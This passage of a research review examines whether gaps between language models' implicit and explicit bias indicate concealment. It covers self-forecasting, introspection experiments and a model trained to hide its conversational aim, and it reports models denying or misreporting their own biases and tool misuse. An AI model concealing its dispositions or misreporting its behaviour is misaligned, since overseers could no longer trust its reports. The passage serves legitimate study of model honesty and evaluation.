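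*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, the preprint of the word-test study, made the prompts public in February 2024. The researchers had already found strong biases in a pilot that ended in January, so familiarity with the prompts can't explain the original result. The models could still have recognised the word lists, which came from published human tests.

In Lee and Lai's study, the term "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and seven times in DeepSeek-R1's, which is direct evidence that Claude recognized the test. Recognition doesn't neatly explain Claude's reversed results, however, because the model mentioned the IAT more often under the counter-stereotypical rule but wrote more under the stereotypical one on the race tests.

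### Safety training and associations learned from text

If safety training causes the gap by changing only a model's answers to direct questions, the model should show similar bias on both measures before training, and training should reduce its explicit bias but leave its implicit bias unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues' finding about human feedback is consistent with this prediction. Bai and colleagues tested only models that had already had further training, so their results can't show what that training changed.

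Apsel and Jones provide indirect evidence about what safety training does. They repeated the word test with neutral words, such as "cause" and "restore", that usually appear near unpleasant or pleasant words. Reasoning didn't reduce these associations in any model. If reasoning weakened learned associations in general, it should have reduced these too. It may instead have brought in values from safety training, which discourages racism and sexism but presumably not a dislike of "cause". However, the comparison used only eight such words, and the researchers couldn't inspect how the companies had trained their models.

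The associations could come from ordinary text. In that case, scores should depend on how often words occur together in the training data, and changing the data should change the scores. Caliskan and colleagues showed in 2017 that word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them, contain associations like those in human IATs. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of .36 between GPT-4's word-test scores and bias in OpenAI's embeddings, or .72 when they averaged across the prompts for each stereotype. They didn't have access to GPT-4's own embeddings, so this is only an approximate check.

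Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases as they explore, so existing text may not be the only source of bias. Learned associations also cannot explain a gap between implicit and explicit measures on their own, because the same text should affect a model's answers to direct questions too. Something else must contribute, such as safety training that corrects the direct answers or a prompt that forces a choice. Researchers could separate these effects by giving one model the same questions before and after safety training, each time with and without a neutral option.

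## What a gap between the two measures shows about a language model

Suppose a chat model writes that women and men are equally suited to any career. It then takes Bai and colleagues' word test and gives most of the work words to Ben and most of the family words to Julia. It is tempting to conclude that the model is hiding a prejudice. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. When asked directly, the model denies a bias.
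2. On an indirect task, it shows that bias.
3. So the model has a biased disposition that it conceals.

Hofmann and colleagues reasoned this way when they concluded that human feedback had taught models to hide racist attitudes. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the weaker claim that training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer, but the biased association remains and drives its decisions. That could be true even if the model had no information about its own association.

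Psychologists had inferred from the same pattern in people that people didn't know their own attitudes. Since the gap can suggest ignorance in a person and secrecy in a model, we can't tell from the gap alone which one is present.

The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because most direct tests are about social groups rather than the model. For example, GPT-4 answered that it could not tell which of two unemployed people had failed to work hard enough. That answer would contradict the model's own pairings only if the question had been about those pairings.

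### Four explanations of the same gap

A chess beginner who always brings her queen out too early has a tendency, whether or not she has noticed it. Similarly, a model can have a disposition without representing it, that is, without any internal state that stands for the fact that it behaves this way. Concealment requires such a representation, so the same gap allows four explanations:

| Explanation | What is true of the model | What would support it |
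|---|---|---|
| Separate responses | Each task elicits its own learned response, with no single disposition behind them | The pairings predict little about the model's behaviour on other tasks |
| Unrepresented disposition | The model has a general tendency but does not represent it | The bias appears on many tasks, but the model forecasts it no better than a well-informed outsider |
| Unelicited knowledge | The model represents the tendency, but the direct question does not bring it out | A change of wording alone produces an accurate report |
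| Concealment | The model represents the tendency and withholds it | The model reports the tendency in some settings and denies it where an admission would have a cost |

Unelicited knowledge and concealment are the hardest pair to separate, because in both cases the model could give an accurate report but doesn't. Researchers could vary the wording of the question and, separately, the consequences of an honest answer. They could also adapt the bogus pipeline by telling the model that they have already measured its bias. Chat models often agree with what users assert, so the researchers would also have to accuse the model of a bias it doesn't have. If it admitted to the false bias as readily as the real one, its admissions would not show that it knew about its bias.

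Even a denial that depends on the consequences could be a reflex, because training may have taught the model to deny bias whenever a question sounds like an accusation, regardless of what it represents about itself. To show that the model is withholding something, researchers would need evidence from inside it that a representation of the bias helps produce the denial.

### Gaps where there is nothing to hide

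Models also show gaps on topics where nobody would suspect concealment. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested the grammar of 21 open-weight models with pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical. They used two measures:

- As an implicit measure, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences.
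- As an explicit measure, they asked the model, for example, which of the two was the better English sentence.

The models did well on both, but the two measures often disagreed about particular pairs. Cohen's kappa was about .25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. There is no reason to expect a model to hide its grammatical knowledge, so the gap more likely arises because producing sentences and answering questions about them draw on partly different knowledge. Pairing words and answering questions about prejudice could also draw on partly different knowledge, although safety training targets prejudice and not grammar.

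Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. Some of the models they compared differed only in the random numbers that training started from. After accounting for how similar two models were, they found no better match between a model's answers and its own probabilities.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that language models' responses to direct and indirect tests of bias were related, which suggests that they are not entirely separate. Straattaal is a way of speaking Dutch associated with young people from several ethnic backgrounds. Across models and prompt conditions, scores on a word test correlated .58 with the models' ratings of ethnic groups. The correlation was .67 when the word test named the language varieties and ethnic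 backgrounds, as the ratings always did.

The figure may be higher because the tasks are more similar, but chance could also explain the difference, since the published p-values imply only about 20 pairs of scores. A correlation across models also does not show that one disposition produces both responses. Models that learned more stereotypes from their training text could score higher on both tests even if they learned each response separately.

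### How a model could forecast its own score

The experiments with people suggest a test that could separate some of these explanations:

1. Run the word test many times on each of several topics and average the model's scores.
2. In a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answers, describe the test and ask it to forecast its score on each topic.
3. Give a second model the same description and ask it to forecast the first model's scores.
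4. Correlate both sets of forecasts with the first model's scores.
5. Train the first model so that its pairings move in one direction and its direct answers in the other, without giving it any examples of forecasts. Then measure everything again.

The second model has the same role as the random stranger in the human studies. Step 5 corresponds to the invented-target experiments, in which people's predictions matched their explicit evaluations and so went in the wrong direction. If a model's forecasts also followed its direct answers, it would probably be inferring its score from what it says about the groups. If the forecasts followed its new pairings instead, it would be using some other information.

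If a model denies a bias but accurately forecasts its own biased responses, that would be evidence that the model represents the bias. It would not be enough to show that the model is concealing the bias, because the question about groups and the request for a forecast may have been about different things.

In some ways the test suits models better than people. Researchers can start a fresh conversation before each question, so that a forecast can't influence the score. They can also train copies of one model differently and compare them. But training may change more than they intend, so they have to repeat every measure in step 5.

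No published study appears to have used this design with an IAT-style test. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) comes close in subject matter. It measures a model's implicit bias and then prompts the model to reflect on that bias, so both measures concern the same groups. But the model judges the bias afterwards instead of predicting it, so it may be inferring the bias from its answers, as any reader could.

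### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the comparison between self-forecasts and another model's forecasts, using simpler behaviour than bias. They asked models to predict features of hypothetical answers, such as the second character of a reply or whether a choice would favour wealth. Models did badly before fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific set of examples. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions and answers about its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a second model on the same kind of examples about the first, and tested both on new sets of tasks.

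| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, simple properties | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, simple properties | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, giving way to a user's hints or doubts | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Because the advantage held in both directions, it can't be due to one model being generally better at prediction. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

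Binder and colleagues also carried out part of step 5. They took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of predictions. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The researchers suggest that a model may simulate itself, internally working out its reply and then reading off the second character. This would give it an advantage over other models in predicting its own replies, but the prediction would reflect only what it was about to write, not a lasting tendency. Simulation would also be harder for longer replies, and the models did fail to predict features of the stories and film reviews they would write. A word test with 14 or more pairings may also be too long to simulate.

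The model had no advantage in the bottom row of the table. That row matters more for questions about bias, because giving way under pressure is closer to a disposition than the second letter of a reply is.

Song and colleagues object that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. Later results are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict both their own behaviour and each other's, and the models did no better on themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, outside models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations by models of other families, even when those models were stronger.

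Part of that advantage could come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had it too. Similarity remains a possible explanation, since a model may interpret a question the same way when it answers and when it explains. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that the most advanced models have privileged access to their own policies, the rules by which they turn inputs into behaviour. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still treats the question as open.

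### Forecasts of demographic bias

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the closest study to a forecast of implicit bias. The researchers asked 12 models to forecast their own behaviour on nine published tests. One of these, DiscrimEval, measures how a model's decisions vary with the demographic group of the person concerned. Others cover behaviour such as giving way to pushback and lying under pressure. For each test, the researchers correlated a model's forecasts for different situations with its actual behaviour in them, much as Hahn and colleagues had done with people's predictions for five IATs.

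They also put the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and they used what the other models forecast about themselves.

| Source of the forecast | Demographic bias | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | −.11 | .04 |
| The model about AI in general, from a description | .15 | .16 |
| The model about itself, shown the test questions | .26 | .24 |
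| The model about AI in general, shown the test questions | .26 | .28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the test questions | .29 | .35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | .31 | .53 |

Models forecast their own behaviour poorly from a description. They did better when they saw the questions, but no better than when they answered about AI in general. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, though averaging gave it a slight advantage by removing some random error. Taken one model at a time, forecasts correlated .27 with the model's own behaviour and .25 with other models' behaviour.

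A model can't show self-knowledge where all models behave alike. On a test of academic subjects, the models shared nearly all of the reliable variation. On demographic bias, however, much of it was specific to each model, so self-knowledge could be detected. Blandfort and Pawar found weak evidence of it. After they controlled for the other models' behaviour, a model's forecasts of its own demographic bias still correlated .15 with its scores (95% interval .05 to .26). As with the comparison between people and random strangers, this doesn't prove introspection, because the forecasts might contain general information about the questions that is missing from the other models' behaviour.

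These forecasts concern decisions rather than word pairings, and no one trained the model to make the two kinds of response differ. Even so, the results fit better with a disposition that the model does not represent than with one it conceals. A model that represented its tendencies but concealed them should have disclosed more when the researchers made admission easier. They did this with a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true of them, so they never have to admit to a particular one. The list experiment also revealed nothing in the cases where direct questions had failed.

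On one test, of whether models misuse tools under pressure, the wording of the question did matter. Models almost always denied that they, or any other model named in the question, would do so. But when asked about AI agents in general, they gave graded answers that tracked their own behaviour fairly well. Those answers expressed knowledge about AI systems at large, although the pattern looks like unelicited knowledge or concealment. Blandfort and Pawar concede that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

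### Reporting preferences that training has put in

Researchers can also give a model a new disposition and test whether the model reports it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without ever describing it. When asked about themselves, the models described their new tendencies with some accuracy.

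Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with other models, changing only a small part of one layer in each. The risk-seeking model then described itself correctly in every answer, and a model trained to write insecure computer code did so in 85%. The researchers could produce nearly the same self-descriptions by adding a single fixed set of numbers to the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text.

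That finding suggests that training may push a model toward risk in general, which would lead it both to choose the gamble and to answer "risk" when someone asks which it prefers. The model would not need to represent anything about its own choices.

A general push can't so easily explain the results of Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. Adam Morris, who had tested how well people report the way they choose between homes and films, was one of the team. The procedure was similar:

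1. The researchers invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a flat.
2. They drew five random weights for each chooser, from −100 to 100, for attributes such as ceiling height.
3. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each chooser, but never showed them the weights.
4. They estimated the weights that each model had learned from its new choices.
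5. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

Reported and learned weights correlated at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to them (.10 and −.01). After training on correct reports for other choosers, the correlations rose to .74 and .75. The same training also raised the correlations for choosers whose preferences the researchers had never set, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70, although common sense could have helped the models with those reports.

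Models can therefore have quite detailed information about their own dispositions, at least when recent training instilled them. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports without introspection. To find out, the researchers would have to make the choices and reports diverge, which they did not try.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to social bias. The questions about weights named the same choosers and attributes as the training examples, whereas a model learns a stereotype from many passages of text that never refer to the model. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, self-prediction improved only on questions that closely matched the training data. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could end up describing how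 it behaved before training.

### Reports of internal states

If a model does represent a bias, it might report it by detecting something in its own activations. Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who correctly reads his temperature off a thermometer would not meet this standard, because a nurse could read it just as well.

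The researchers tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models each wrote a sentence and judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature was. The models were no more accurate at judging their own temperature than one another's.

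*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports better evidence that a model can access its own internal states. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, recorded the activation pattern that a word such as "bread" produces, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before it wrote anything that could reveal the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

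In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected concept affected the same answer in which the model denied detecting it. This is a small gap between what a model reports and how it behaves. Lindsey knows the internal state because he created it, but he can't tell from the denial whether the model failed to represent the concept or something else, such as a habit of refusing, blocked the report.

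Such habits affect reports. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in these exercises. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better, although some of them also claimed to detect thoughts when there were none. Training can therefore suppress an accurate report without giving the model any aim to deceive.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successes show that a model monitors its own states. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in a prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Both models still failed to tell the prompts from real injections when the researchers offered "manipulated by text" as a third answer. The models may have detected only that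 something was unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also argues that models can detect an injection without knowing its content. Neither result rules out better performance by Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test in this way.

If models can detect only what is unusual in their own states, that ability would be of little use for finding a stereotype, because an association learned in training is part of a model's normal state.

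Singh and colleagues also argue that to introspect, a model must not only have access to an internal state but also represent that state as its own. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be highly accurate without representing anything about itself. Similarly, an accurate forecast of a word-test score would show that the model has the information, but showing that it represents itself as biased would also require evidence from its internal workings.

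### A model that researchers trained to keep a secret

Researchers could more easily judge whether a gap is evidence of concealment if they could compare an ordinary model with one that they know is concealing something. A game called Make Me Say, which Betley and colleagues used and Bozoukov and colleagues repeated, partly provides this comparison. The researchers train a model to steer a conversation so that the other player says a particular word, such as "ring". The model must not use the word itself or reveal its aim, and the other player doesn't know about the game.

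Here the researchers trained the model to have an aim and withhold it, so they did not have to infer the secret from a mismatch between two tests. When they asked the model outside the game which word it wanted the user to say, or put the question in other ways, about two-thirds of its answers fitted the target "ring" and just over half fitted the target "spring". The information was therefore available to the model in some form.

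The contrast is only partial, because the model hid its aim during play but often revealed it when asked. For a closer contrast, researchers could train a model to hold an objective and deny it under direct questioning. They could run the forecasting test and the list experiment on that model before trying them on an ordinary one. If the methods missed the planted objective, their failure to find a hidden objective in an ordinary model would be little evidence that none exists.

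Without such knowledge of the training, even a suspicious denial is hard to interpret. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined models that favoured their preferred activity in choices that they presented as random. To estimate how often bias decided the choice, the study assumes that an unbiased run picks the preferred activity half the time and a biased run always does:

share of biased runs = 2 × (share of runs that pick the preferred activity − .5)

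A model that picked its preferred activity 70% of the time would therefore be biased in 40% of its runs. The models rarely reported this bias, and usually described the choice as random or as their best attempt at randomness. A model hiding its preference would write that, but so would a model with no information that the preference had affected its choice. People can give a wrong explanation without lying, as did those who chose the stockings on the right and praised the knit.

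### Direct questions as a guide to behaviour

Whichever explanation is correct, a gap shows that direct questions alone are a poor guide to how the model behaves on the indirect task. Finding out how a model pairs names with words or ranks job applicants requires testing it on that particular task.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models that answered from a description estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. When nobody can test a model directly, the measured behaviour of similar models is usually a better guide than the model's own prediction.

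Some models, such as the three closed models in *ImplicitBBQ*, show little or no gap, but researchers have to use both measures to find that out.
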